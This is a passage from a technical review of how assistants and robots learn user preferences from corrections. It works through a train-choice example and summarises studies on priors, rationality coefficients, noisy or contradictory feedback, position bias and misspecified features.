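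Sharing can also make results worse. HierTS, an older method that learns only the population's average, removed 23% of the avoidable regret in one group, compared with 30% without sharing, although it helped in the other two groups. Puech and colleagues found that the spread around the average mattered most. One Gaussian with a learned covariance did as well as the mixture, while a single tight cluster raised avoidable regret by 9% to 30% across the three groups. This agrees with the covariance result in *Agentic-Priors*.

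CODuel has no regret bound and no guarantee against harmful sharing. Its only protection is the check on predictions. In a simulation where users had nothing in common, sharing without the check raised avoidable regret by 13% compared with not sharing, and adding the check removed this increase. But the check uses averages over earlier students, so it can't protect one unusual student in an otherwise similar population.

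A language model simulated the students, so the results are limited evidence about people. On 204 comparisons, the model agreed with two researchers 74% and 73% of the time, and the two researchers agreed with each other 70% of the time. A real service would have to store and combine its users' choices, and some users might object to that.

### Using fewer weights

An assistant with fewer weights needs fewer corrections. Suppose the designer replaces "quick" and "direct" with a single feature, "convenient", equal to their average. A, B and C then score 0.15, 0.80 and 0.95 on convenience. If the two remaining weights sum to one, the assistant has only one unknown to learn, and a correction that moves B above A rules out every convenience weight below 0.38.

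The drawback is that the assistant can no longer tell a traveller in a hurry from one who hates changing trains. For the user with weights w*, adding the weights on "quick" and "direct" gives 0.3 for cheapness and 0.7 for convenience. The assistant would put C first, with a regret of 0.03. That regret is small on this list, but a slow direct train and a fast one with a change could look equally convenient.

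Instead of merging features, a designer can assume that most weights are zero without knowing which ones. This often seems realistic. In the benchmark used in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, each task had 20 to 30 possible criteria, and a simulated user cared about two to four of them on average. But the assistant may drop a feature that matters to only a few people.

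*High-dimensional Regret Minimization* (2025) combines this assumption with a fallback. Its algorithm first looks for the attributes that matter to the user, then for the user's favourite option. If the user stops answering too soon, or never starts, it returns a short list chosen so that the best option on it is never much worse than the best available, whatever weights the user gives the attributes.

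With room for two trains, that list would contain A and C. For any non-negative weights, the better of the two falls short of the best train by at most 25%. The largest possible shortfall is 33% for A and B, and 44% for B and C. The user's favourite, B, is missing from the list, but C is worth only 4% less to them. A short list suits a user who rarely corrects anything, though they have to choose from it on every trip.

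### Asking the user

Questions can reach preferences that corrections never touch. Before the first trip that needs a change, an assistant could ask whether the user would pay more to avoid it. As a formula, the expected information gain of a question is

H(answer) − Σ P(w) H(answer | w),

where H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits.

Suppose a new user's weights are equally likely to be ŵ, w* or (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), the last of which describes someone in a hurry. The assistant can ask either about A and C or about B and C, and β = 5.

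| Question | Chance of choosing C under ŵ, w* and the hurried vector | H(answer) | Average H if the weights were known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or C? | 33%, 89%, 93% | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.26 bits |
| B or C? | 39%, 46%, 74% | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.07 bits |

The assistant should ask about A and C. If the user picks C, the hurried vector and w* become more likely, and C is the best train to show. If the user picks A, ŵ becomes much more likely, and the assistant should show B. B is a better choice than A because the assistant still gives w* a 13% chance, and a user with weights w* would lose far more from A than a user with weights ŵ would lose from B.

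Whether to ask depends on how much the answer would improve the recommendation. If the assistant doesn't ask, it shows C, with an expected utility of 0.690. Asking about A and C raises this to 0.706, and asking about B and C raises it to 0.696. A gain of 0.016 on one trip hardly justifies an interruption, but the gains could add up for someone who travels every week. Users who never correct the assistant may not answer its questions either, so asking probably helps new users more.

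In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues tested a method that learns how preferences correlate across a population and then asks each new user up to five questions. By the benchmark's measure, its answers to medical, mathematical and other reasoning problems matched simulated users' preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a questioning policy trained by reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement came from the population model, and choosing the questions adaptively saved only about one question per conversation. Puech and colleagues found no significant benefit from planning for later questions when choosing pairs of answers. A simple way of choosing questions may therefore be enough once the population model provides a good prior.

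Asking badly chosen questions can be worse than asking none. Bose, Li and colleagues cite an evaluation in which 29% of language models' attempts to ask about preferences led to replies that suited the user less than a generic one.

### Drawing more from each comparison

One comparison can also count as partial evidence about others. *Preference is More than Comparisons* (Wang, Sun and Li, 2026) develops this idea for dueling bandit algorithms that use no weights. These algorithms record how often each option has beaten each other option and put a confidence interval around each estimated probability of winning. After n comparisons of a pair, the width of its interval is proportional to 1/√n. Without this idea, a person's choice of B over A gives such an algorithm no information about C.

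Wang and colleagues add related comparisons to the count, each with a relevance ρ between 0 and 1. The width becomes proportional to 1/(ρ̄√n), where n now counts both types of comparison and ρ̄ is their average relevance, with direct comparisons counting as 1. Suppose the user has chosen B over A once and has also compared A with a train that leaves five minutes after B. If that comparison has a relevance of 0.9, the interval for A and B narrows by 26%, nearly as much as the 29% from a second direct comparison. If its relevance is only 0.2, the interval widens by 18%. A related comparison helps only if

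ρ > ρ̄n(√(1 + 1/n) − 1).

The threshold is 0.41 after one direct comparison and approaches 0.5 as more are made, so weakly related evidence is most useful at the beginning.

Their regret bound grows as (K²/ρ_min) log T, where K is the number of groups of related options or the size of the largest group, whichever is greater, and ρ_min is the lowest relevance used. For 100 journeys in ten groups of ten, with a lowest relevance of 0.5, K²/ρ_min is 200, compared with 10,000 if all the journeys were unrelated. The bound assumes that relevance is mutual and that the relevance values are correct. In practice, these values come from similarity scores and from annotations by the user or a language model, so the method may replace some comparisons with questions about relevance.

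In simulations based on group preferences for ten types of sushi and ten cars, the new algorithms had lower regret than five existing ones over 2,000 comparisons. Methods that fit weights did worst, which Wang and colleagues attribute mainly to the model matching the data poorly. In a harder test with about 10,000 possible pairs and only 200 comparisons, methods that fit weights did better than those that treated every option as unrelated.

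When an agent has explicit weights, a correction to one option already affects others with related features, which is why moving B above A also raised C. Adding related comparisons by hand would help little unless the features miss some important similarity. Even 200 comparisons is far more than most people would give a travel assistant.

### How strong the prior should be

A strong prior protects the estimate from a mistaken correction but also delays the effect of a genuine one. Under the additive rule, a smaller step size means a stronger prior. For example, a step size of 0.015 could represent a strong prior and 0.1 a weak one.

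Suppose a user whose true weights are ŵ moves B above A by accident. A stays first under the strong prior, but under the weak prior B replaces it, and the user loses 0.05 per trip until they move A back. A user with weights w* who makes the same move on purpose gets B on the next trip under the weak prior. Under the strong prior they have to make the move three times, so they see A on two extra trips and lose 0.88 in total. If each accidental move affects only one trip, the weak prior is better here unless accidental moves outnumber genuine ones by more than about seventeen to one. That ratio would be lower if an accident could put a very bad train first.

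The Swiss travel data in *Agentic-Priors* show a similar trade-off. Arcanjo, Li and Stein also asked the language model for a plausible range around each amount and used those narrow ranges to set the prior's variances. Accuracy began at 66.5% with this narrow prior and 62.5% with their usual, wider one, but after six choices it was 70.1% with the narrow prior and 72.4% with the wide one. They had to widen the stated ranges about sixteenfold before learning was as fast as with their usual prior. A language model's stated uncertainty is therefore a poor guide to how strong the prior should be.

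A designer can think of a prior's strength as a number of imaginary observations. *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits* (2026) describes LOLA, a system that adds a language model's predictions to the data as a fixed number of extra samples. The same conversion works for the Kalman filter in the train example. With a noise variance of 0.05, a prior variance of 0.01 on "cheap" is equivalent to five direct measurements of that weight, and 0.04 on "direct" is equivalent to 1.25. The designer can then ask whether the evidence behind each weight justifies that many measurements.

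Nobody can set this number when a language model both supplies the prior and makes the choices. In *Semantic Bandits* (2026), language models chose among three options with fixed rewards, so trying each option once revealed the best. Changing only the options' names moved the models' performance from nearly the best possible to nearly the worst.

The strength of the prior can also differ between weights. Hardly anyone would rather pay more for an otherwise identical journey, so it is safe to use a strong prior that the weight on "cheap" is positive. People disagree much more about changing trains, so the prior on "direct" should be weak enough for one or two corrections to move it.

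## Learning when corrections are wrong or contradict each other

Corrections can be wrong in different ways, and a defence against one kind of error may not work against another. A slip is an isolated accident, such as misreading a fare or dragging the wrong train, and the error can go in any direction. A careless user makes slips often. A bias pushes corrections the same way each time, as when someone keeps choosing the train at the top of the screen because of its position. Corrections contradict each other when no set of weights can satisfy them all. The cause might be a slip, carelessness or a real change in the user's preferences.

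### What more corrections can fix

Suppose the assistant decides whether the user prefers A or B by taking a majority vote over repeated corrections to that pair.

| Share of corrections that are wrong | Majority wrong after 1 correction | After 5 | After 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (occasional slips) | 10% | 0.9% | almost never |
| 25% (a careless user) | 25% | 10% | 0.3% |
| 60% (a strong bias) | 60% | 68% | 85% |

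The additive rule follows the same pattern. If a share q of the corrections are reversed, the average correction is (1 − 2q)Δ. When 10% are reversed, the average is 0.8Δ, so the estimate still moves in the right direction but more slowly. When 60% are reversed, it is −0.2Δ, and more corrections make the estimate worse.

A bias may also be undetectable in the data. If the app prints fares in large type, the user might give the fare too much weight in every choice. All the corrections would then fit a single preference vector other than w*, and the assistant would become increasingly confident in that vector.

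Shivaswamy and Joachims tested a simulated user who sometimes returned a random result but whose corrections recovered half of the lost utility on average. Regret still fell to zero, and after many rounds it was about the same as with reliable feedback. However, when the system already shows the best option, no correction can improve it, so corrections can recover half of the lost utility on average only if the user makes no harmful changes at that point. The simulated mistakes therefore had to disappear as the system improved, but a real user can still spoil a perfect list by accident. If the user of the train assistant replaced B with A on one trip in ten, the average slack would be 0.044, and with α = 0.5 the regret bound could never fall below 0.088.

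In other experiments, the mistakes persisted. For web search, the simulated user inspected the top 10 or 25 results and moved the five with the highest relevance ratings to the top. No set of weights could reproduce those ratings exactly, so the corrections never quite matched the utility the system was learning. Regret levelled off above zero, as expected from the slack term in the bound. It was slightly higher when the user inspected 25 results, because a larger set contains more results rated too highly by mistake. For films, the user saw ratings rounded to whole numbers, and regret was higher than without noise.

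The additive rule coped with this noise better than the periodically retrained support vector machine did over most of the range on both datasets. *Preference-based optimization from noisy pairwise comparisons* (Wang, Wang and Johansson, 2025) analyses a trial-and-error method similar to the dueling bandit. The method's error bound also contains a noise term that more rounds do not remove. But the method still approached the optimum in simulations of a simple control system, so the term may be mostly an artifact of the proof.

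### Setting β too high or too low

The rationality coefficient, β, determines how many mistakes the assistant expects. Suppose a user with weights w* and a true β of 5 ranks A and B ten times. They make one mistake on average, but have a 26% chance of making two or more. The table shows how an assistant comparing w* with ŵ would interpret eight correct rankings and two mistakes.

| β the assistant assumes | One correct order | One mistake | Eight correct orders and two mistakes |
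|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 to 1 for w* | 1.3 to 1 for ŵ | 3.4 to 1 for w* |
| 5 | 2.1 to 1 for w* | 5.6 to 1 for ŵ | 10 to 1 for w* |
| 20 | 3.7 to 1 for w* | 4,850 to 1 for ŵ | 645 to 1 for ŵ |

If β is too low, the assistant reaches the right conclusion with less confidence than it should. If β is too high, two mistakes outweigh eight correct answers, and the assistant becomes almost certain of the wrong vector.

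*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) proves that this asymmetry is general. Under the true weights, the probability of a mistaken choice is at most exp(−β × the utility it loses), so the evidence a mistake provides against those weights can grow exponentially with β. If the user never makes mistakes, the true weights remain among the best explanations of the data whatever β is. Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring toward a low β when no good estimate is available.

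Assuming a low β does hurt agents that choose their own questions. In one simulation, people were very reliable when comparing two paths (β = 10) and very unreliable when demonstrating a path (β = 0.1). A robot that assumed β = 1 for both underestimated how reliable the comparisons were, so it chose worse questions. An assistant should have separate β values for edits, reranks and flags if some are harder to make than others. Ghosal and colleagues also found that comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when people were unreliable at both, and less informative when people were reliable. This suggests asking a careless user to choose between two trains rather than edit a whole itinerary.

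### Why choices alone don't reveal β

Doubling β has the same effect as doubling every weight, so choice data alone cannot separate β from the length of the weight vector. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that estimating β requires a calibration reward, a goal whose value the researcher already knows. If the weights must sum to one, the assistant can estimate β from ordinary corrections, but the estimate combines how strongly the user feels with how carefully they choose.

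An estimate of β is also unreliable when there are few corrections. As long as some set of weights explains every correction so far, raising β makes those corrections more probable, so the best-fitting β is infinite. Some set of weights always explains a single correction, so after the first one the assistant would assume that the person is perfectly reliable, with almost no evidence. A prior on β, based on earlier users, prevents this.

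Ghosal and colleagues calibrated β by giving people known goals. In simulations with four practice goals and five answers per goal, the fitted value worked almost as well as the true one. They also had seven people each compare and demonstrate paths for five goals. Demonstrating was difficult because the controls made the agent slip. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which people nearly always got right. For the train assistant, a practice goal might be to find the cheapest direct train for a friend. This would measure how often people misread or mishandle the list, but not how unsure they are about their own tastes. Most users wouldn't tolerate giving twenty practice answers, so a designer could collect them from a test panel instead.

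Fitting β can partly compensate for some biases. It reduced regret for simulated people who were short-sighted or paid attention only to the most intense moments, though an accurate model of the bias often did much better. Fitting β didn't help for simulated people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes.

### Allowing for random corrections

With any β well above zero, the choice formula assumes that mistakes are rare when one option is much better than the other. An accidental tap is equally likely however far apart the options are. The mixture likelihood allows for this by assuming that a share ε of corrections is random:

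P(c | w) = (1 − ε)P₀(c | w) + ε/n,

where P₀ is the original likelihood and n is the number of possible corrections. The survey describes this fixed error probability as an alternative to β, but an agent can use both.

Suppose the assistant is considering two hypotheses about a user, with prior probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The user makes a correction that has a probability of 0.2 under the first hypothesis and 0.9 under the second. By Bayes' rule, the second hypothesis rises to

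(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.53.

If 30% of corrections are random and there are two possible corrections, the likelihoods become 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.29 and 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.15 = 0.78. The probability of the second hypothesis then rises only to 0.40, so the first is still more probable.

| Agreeing corrections | Second hypothesis, no random corrections | With ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
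| 1 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| 6 | over 0.99 | 0.99 |

The mixture is more robust, but it needs about one and a half times as many corrections to reach the same confidence. This can change the recommendation when the user has made only one or two corrections, but it hardly matters after six.

With two possible corrections, the mixture limits how much a single correction can change the odds between two hypotheses to a factor of (2 − ε)/ε, which is 5.7 for ε = 0.3 and 19 for ε = 0.1. In the earlier example with β = 20, eight correct orders and two mistakes favoured the wrong vector by 645 to 1. Adding ε = 0.1 without changing β makes the odds 63 to 1 in favour of w*. A small ε therefore helps protect against a β that is too high. A designer can get a rough lower limit on ε from how often users undo a correction within seconds.

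### Contradictions and how to handle them

*Cost-Adaptive Recourse Recommendation by Adaptive Preference Elicitation* (2024) defines an inconsistency as a cycle of three preferences. The user of the train assistant would create one by ranking B above A, A above C and C above B on different occasions. The three feature differences sum to zero, so ŵ·Δ can't be positive for all of them. Corrections to different lists can also conflict without forming a cycle. If the weights can take any sign, the corrections conflict if and only if positive multiples of some of their feature differences add up to zero.

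If an agent treats each correction as a hard inequality, contradictory corrections rule out every possible set of weights. *RoDiF* (2026), which deals with robots that learn from human preferences, avoids this with a voting rule. The designer sets an upper limit, γ, on the share of wrong labels, and the robot looks for parameters that satisfy at least (1 − γ)N of the N labels, rounded down. With γ = 0.2, a single correction to the train list would have no effect, because the required number rounds down to zero. After a second identical correction, the required number would be one, so the agent would have to satisfy both. The share of wrong labels can exceed the limit in small samples, though. If 10% of corrections are slips, 8% of users will make at least two in their first five, which is more than γ = 0.2 allows.

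The recourse method similarly allows a fixed percentage of preferences to be violated. *An incremental preference elicitation-based approach to learning potentially non-monotonic preferences* (2024) instead adds error variables, so the fitted preferences can violate an answer to some degree. It also notes that most methods for inconsistent answers assume all the answers are available at once, whereas a correction loop receives them one at a time.

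Rules that keep a single estimate have simpler defences. The table assumes the additive rule, starting from ŵ. In the accident in the last column, someone who prefers A moves B above A once.

| Defence | What a genuine correction needs to put B first | What the accident does |
|---|---|---|
| None (η = 0.1) | one correction | B replaces A |
| Smaller step (η = 0.025) | two corrections | A stays first |
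| Use the average of the last six estimates | two corrections | A stays first for two trips, then B replaces it |
| Update every five trips with the average Δ, counting silence as zero | three corrections in the same five trips | A stays first |
| Wait for a second agreeing correction | two corrections | nothing |
| Ask the user to confirm | one correction and one answer | nothing, if the user answers correctly |

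Averaging past estimates only delays the effect of a slip, so it helps if a later correction reverses the slip in time. Batching lets opposite corrections cancel before the user sees their effect, but the user may get A for five trips. Capping the passive-aggressive step prevents a correction between similar trains from changing the estimate too much. Waiting for a second correction protects best against isolated slips and is easy to implement, because two corrections broadly agree if the product of their feature differences, Δ₁·Δ₂, is positive. But someone who corrects the assistant once and sees no change may stop correcting it. None of the rules in the table that work without asking the user can remove a bias, because biased corrections agree with each other.

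Some contradictions aren't worth asking about. Suppose the user has ranked A and B both ways, leaving ŵ and w* equally probable. The assistant should show B, which loses only 0.05 if ŵ is right. Even a perfectly reliable answer would save an average of only 0.025 per trip, so the assistant can leave the contradiction unresolved. If one candidate instead put all its weight on fares and the other put all its weight on avoiding changes, the answer would be worth 0.20.

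*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) adds that finding the smallest set of conflicting requirements may lead to a different repair than finding the best consistent set. If the user has put B first three times and A first once, the smallest conflict is one correction of each kind, which doesn't show which to drop. The largest consistent set keeps the three corrections for B and drops the one for A. Asking the user can't help when a request is impossible, such as a direct train on a route that has none, so the user has to relax a requirement.

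### Position bias and perturbed rankings

People tend to click whatever is near the top, so clicks are biased by how the assistant orders its results. Radlinski's *Evaluating the Robustness of Learning from Implicit Feedback* simulated many kinds of search behaviour and found that learning from clicks could be "surprisingly robust". However, *Stable Coactive Learning via Perturbation* (2013) found that the coactive algorithms of the time could be unstable and ineffective when bias and noise were significant.

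The train list shows one way this can happen. Suppose a user with weights w* prefers train B to train A, and clicks the lower train 45% of the time when it is better but only 5% of the time when it is worse. Once B is on top, clicking it changes nothing, so the only updates come from mistaken clicks on A. With η = 0.1, each mistake puts A back on top until the user next clicks B. The ranking never settles, and A is first on 10% of trips however long the assistant runs.

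*Stable Coactive Learning via Perturbation* proposes showing users slightly perturbed rankings. In the train example, the assistant could swap A and B at random on half the trips. Each train would then be listed first equally often, so the advantage of the top position would cancel out. The assistant would receive evidence for B on 22.5% of trips and for A on 2.5%, whichever train it currently favours. The additive rule would keep raising the weight on "direct", but the logistic rule would stop when it gave B a 90% chance of beating A, which is the correct probability for w* with β = 5.

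The paper proves regret bounds for its algorithm and reports that it substantially outperformed existing methods on benchmarks and in a study on a live search engine. But perturbation also makes some rankings worse, and *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) gives this as a reason to avoid it. If the agent swapped A and B on half the trips, the user would lose 0.22 per trip on average, five times the loss from the instability that swapping removes. Swapping B and C would lose only 0.015. Perturbation therefore works better for long lists of similar results with frequent clicks than for short lists where mistakes are serious.

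*Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* instead leaves the ranking alone and corrects for the bias statistically. A standard correction divides each click by the probability that the user looked at that position. If people look at the third result half as often as the first, a click on the third counts twice as much. The assistant needs a good estimate of those probabilities, and a rare click far down the list can have a very large effect.

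### Biases that follow the option

Random swaps don't help when the bias moves with the option, as it would if fares appeared in large type. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) simulated such a case using questions designed to trigger common reasoning errors, with three out of four labels favouring the biased answer. Training with a fixed β reduced language models' accuracy from 42.4% to about 1.7%. The result was much the same for every fixed β they tried, because changing β scales the evidence on both sides equally.

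They then gave each label its own β. Another language model estimated the probability, D, that the chosen answer reflected a bias, and the label received

β = σ(k(θ − D)),

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to a half and k sets how sharply it falls. Accuracy rose to 67.6%. To reverse a three-to-one majority, an unbiased label needs more than three times the weight of a biased one, so a great deal depends on the judge. For the 21 kinds of bias that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, accuracy improved by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four kinds where it did little better than guess, the improvement was at most one point.

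Unlike preferences about trains, these questions had correct answers. A judge can't tell whether someone who keeps choosing cheap trains is thrifty or has been swayed by the large type. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism when a system overrides what people chose. For an assistant with a few weights, changing the display is safer than discounting the user's corrections.

### Noisy corrections from users who make few of them

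Most research on noisy preferences uses far more data than one person supplies. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found that a learning trend persisted even when noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, although its authors suspect that noisy data need more samples before the trend becomes clear. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) simulated random label errors at rates of up to 40%, with 2,000 or 8,000 comparisons and 10 or 50 features. By contrast, *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) cites findings that Bradley-Terry models deteriorate when more than 10% of labels are wrong, and that human labellers disagree about 25% of the time. For a single pair of trains, if 10% of corrections are slips, the majority of three corrections is right 97% of the time. If 25% are slips, nine corrections are needed for the majority to be right 95% of the time.

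The most relevant recent result for small samples comes from pooling similar users. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, studied robots whose users label short stretches of movement as good or bad. Their method, PREC, first learns features from all users' movement data without looking at the labels, so label errors can't distort the features. It then sorts the users into a fixed number of groups by repeating two steps:

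1. It assigns each user to the group whose reward model best explains that user's labels.
2. It retrains each group's model on its members' labels, giving everyone else's labels a small weight so that a group with few members doesn't overfit.

In four simulated walking and running tasks with few and noisy labels, PREC did better than training a separate model for each user, and it did better than a single shared model on all three measures of overall welfare. Kim and colleagues prove that repeating the steps never worsens the objective they optimise, but the groups can still be wrong. The designer also has to choose the number of groups, and someone with unusual preferences may not fit any of them.

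Pooling protects a group's weights from one member's mistakes, but the assistant still has to assign each user to a group using that user's own corrections. Suppose two equally common groups have weights ŵ and w*, and β = 5. A new user who belongs with w* moves B above A twice and then makes one slip. The probability of w* is then only 43%, so the assistant would put this user in the wrong group. It could instead average the two groups' weights in proportion to their probabilities, which gives (0.47, 0.26, 0.27) and ranks B first.

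## Corrections that change more than the person meant, or that the features cannot express

Suppose a traveller's true weights are (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). The assistant's original estimate, ŵ = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), correctly gives price twice the weight of speed and is wrong only about changing trains. When the traveller moves B above A to avoid a change, Δ is (-0.4, 0.3, 1.0), and the additive rule raises the weight on "direct". It also lowers the weight on "cheap" and raises the weight on "quick", because B happens to cost more and run faster. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning.

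The side effects build up if direct trains usually cost more and run faster, because each further correction pushes the estimate the same way. By the time the weight on "direct" equals the weight on "cheap", the estimate is (0.46, 0.41, 0.46), and price counts for little more than speed. On a route where every train is direct, the assistant would then choose a train that scores 0.4 higher for speed and 0.3 lower for price than the alternative. The traveller would lose 0.04 by this choice and would have to make another correction to undo the earlier ones.

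### Updating one feature at a time

Losey and colleagues propose a rule that assumes each correction is meant to change a single feature, although the next correction may be about another. They start from what an ideal correction would look like. Someone who wants to change only weight i would alter the output in the way the agent itself would if that weight changed. Let Jᵢ be the rate at which the features of the agent's best output change as weight i changes. An ideal Δ then points along Jᵢ. Real people only come close, so the likelihood is

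P(Δ | i) ∝ exp(|Jᵢ·Δ|).

The absolute value allows for people who want the weight to fall. The most likely target is the feature with the largest |Jᵢ·Δ|.

A moving robot has no time to calculate Jᵢ, so Losey and colleagues assume that changing weight i mainly changes feature i. Jᵢ is then a list of zeros with a 1 in position i, and |Jᵢ·Δ| equals |Δᵢ|. The agent finds the feature that changed most, adds ηΔᵢ to its weight and leaves the other weights unchanged.

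When B moves above A, the largest entry in Δ is the 1.0 for directness. With η = 0.1, the new estimate is (0.6, 0.3, 0.2), which ranks B first and still gives price twice the weight of speed.

Like Losey and O'Malley's filter, the derivation assumes that options vary smoothly, and the trains on a short list don't. But there is another reason to choose the largest entry. The feature that changed most needs the smallest adjustment to its weight to put B first. If only one weight changed, "direct" would have to rise by just over 0.05, "cheap" to fall by 0.125, or "quick" to rise by 0.17.

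That is weak evidence of what the traveller meant. If the three features were equally likely targets beforehand, the simplified formula gives directness a probability of 49%, price 27% and speed 24%. The rule treats the most likely explanation as certain. An untested compromise would be to multiply each entry of the step by the probability of that feature. The estimate would then be (0.589, 0.307, 0.149), which narrowly puts B first.

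### How the one-feature rule performed

Losey and colleagues first compared the two rules in a simulation of a robot carrying coffee. The simulated person wanted the cup nearer the table and didn't care how near it came to their body. With perfect corrections, both rules learned the right weights. With noisy corrections that tended to pull the cup towards the person, the additive rule learned a false preference about that distance, which the person then had to undo. The person corrected the robot during an average of 5.24 timesteps with the additive rule and 3.56 with the one-feature rule. This test favored the one-feature rule because only one weight needed to change and the bias affected another.

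The results were more mixed when 12 people corrected a real robot arm. In one task the robot carried a cup too high above the table. In the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. Each participant tried both rules.

| Result with the one-feature rule | One weight wrong (height) | Two weights wrong (height and angle) |
|---|---|---|
| Updates in the wrong direction | fewer | fewer |
| Match between final and true weights | no significant difference | better |
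| Cup height on the path finally learned | worse | better |
| Cup angle on the path finally learned | better | better |
| Time and force spent correcting | no significant difference | no significant difference |

When height was the only thing wrong, the rule protected the angle, which was already right, but learned less about height. Losey and colleagues suggest that learning one feature at a time helps more when the teaching task is complicated. Another possible reason is that some pushes meant to lower the cup tilted it more than they lowered it, so the rule updated the angle and learned nothing about height.

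In a survey, participants judged the one-feature rule better at picking up what they intended and said they had less to undo, but they did not feel significantly more successful at teaching the robot. The researchers had told them which rule was running, and all but one had a technical background, so their ratings may not reflect how ordinary users would react.

### When the largest change is not the reason

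The one-feature rule compares the entries of Δ with one another, so it needs features on comparable scales. Losey and colleagues normalised their features to be equally sensitive. If the scales are mismatched, the additive rule takes steps of the wrong size, but the one-feature rule can update the wrong weight.

Even when every feature is on a scale from 0 to 1, the rule can still adjust the wrong one. A train is either direct or not, so any change in directness spans the whole scale. Suppose the assistant shows C, and someone who doesn't mind changing trains picks A for its fare. Δ is (0.7, -0.6, -1.0), so the rule lowers "direct" and leaves "cheap" unchanged. Dividing each entry by the feature's standard deviation across the three trains doesn't fix this, because "quick" then has the largest entry in absolute value, at 2.45, just ahead of "cheap" at 2.44.

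Correlated features break the assumption that changing a weight mainly changes its own feature. Fast trains are often direct, so when a traveller in a hurry replaces A with C, Δ is (-0.7, 0.6, 1.0) and the rule raises the weight on "direct". But starting from ŵ, no increase in that weight could put C first, because B is also direct and scores higher on the other two features combined. Raising "quick" or lowering "cheap" far enough would work. An assistant with a short list can test, for each weight, whether changing it alone could put the chosen train first.

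The one-feature rule also suits clumsy edits better than choices between complete options. Someone who tilts a cup while lowering it does so by accident, whereas someone who picks B has seen the higher fare and accepted it. For the user with weights w*, who values price only 1.5 times as much as speed, the additive rule's side effect was an improvement because it moved that ratio from 2 to 1.7, while the one-feature rule would have left it unchanged. The additive rule is therefore the better default when a correction is a choice between whole trains, unless the user keeps having to undo its side effects.

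### When no feature records what the user wants

Suppose a fourth train, D, scores (0.2, 0.3, 1.0). D is direct, like B, but costs more and takes longer. It also has a quiet carriage, which the feature map doesn't record. A user who wants quiet replaces B with D on five trips, and each time Δ is (-0.3, -0.3, 0). This is misspecification, because no setting of the agent's weights can express a preference for quiet.

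A user with non-negative weights should never prefer D to B. The closest match is (0, 0, 1), which describes someone who cares only about direct trains and would be indifferent between the two. With β fixed at 5, the five corrections are about 9 times as likely under this vector as under w*. The assistant would conclude that the user cares about neither fares nor speed, when the user was only willing to pay somewhat more and travel somewhat more slowly for quiet. A full posterior doesn't prevent this mistake, because it compares weight vectors only with one another and doesn't test whether any of them fits.

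In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) instead infer β together with the weights. A high β fits the data if some weight vector explains the correction well; otherwise only a low β fits. At β = 0 every weight vector makes the correction equally probable, so the agent keeps its prior. If the train assistant gave β = 0 and β = 5 equal prior probability, the five corrections would favour (0, 0, 1) over w* by only 1.8 to 1.

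### Shrinking the update

A grid over weights and β is practical for three features, but it was too slow for a robot that had to respond while someone was pushing it. Bobu and colleagues derived a faster update in three steps.

**Estimating β from effort.** They assume that a person first decides what features the path should have and then chooses a push to produce them. Let u be the actual push and u* the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the known features. After an approximation, the logarithm of the push's likelihood is

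−βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) + (k/2) log β

plus a constant. Here k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is how much the person minds effort. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

Suppose the robot moves in a vertical plane, height is its only feature, and both λ and the strength of the push are 1. A push 10° from straight down gives a β̂ of about 33, while one 60° from straight down gives about 1.3. A mostly sideways push is an inefficient way to lower a cup, so the person was probably trying to change something else.

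Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to correct a particular feature and recorded one push at a time. They then calculated β̂ with that feature included in the robot's model, and again without it. The estimates were significantly higher with the feature included. The robot can use the distributions of β̂ in the two cases to calculate the probability that its features explain a new push.

**Weighting the two explanations.** If the known features explain the correction, its likelihood is proportional to exp(w·Δ), as in the Bayesian derivation of the additive rule. If they don't, Δ is random noise, and its likelihood is the same for every w. Let G₁ be the probability that the features explain the correction times the likelihood of Δ in that case, and let G₀ be the same product for the case where they don't. With a Gaussian prior of variance s² around ŵ, the most probable w maximises

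exp(−‖w − ŵ‖²/(2s²)) × (G₁ + G₀).

Only G₁ depends on w, and its gradient is G₁Δ. Setting the derivative of the whole expression to zero gives

w = ŵ + s² × G₁/(G₁ + G₀) × Δ.

This is the additive step multiplied by the probability that the known features explain the correction, so a probability of 1 gives the additive rule and 0 leaves the estimate unchanged. G₁ depends on the new w, so the agent has to solve the equation numerically. If the full step is 0.1, moving B above A changes the train assistant's list only when the probability is above 0.4.

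People's corrections often change several features at once, so Bobu and colleagues estimate β separately for each feature. This can reduce both side effects on known features and false learning caused by missing ones.

### What the smaller updates achieved

Bobu and colleagues then ran a study in which 12 people corrected either the height or the angle of a cup. For each kind of correction, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. When the feature was missing, shrinking the update led to significantly less regret than the additive rule (p = 0.001). It also shortened the path the weights took during learning (p = 0.0025), which suggests that they moved back and forth less. When the robot had the feature, the two methods didn't differ significantly on either measure.

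The smaller updates protected the robot from learning the wrong things but could not teach it the missing feature. Consistent with this, survey participants noticed less unintended learning but did not think that the robot understood them better or completed the task more successfully.

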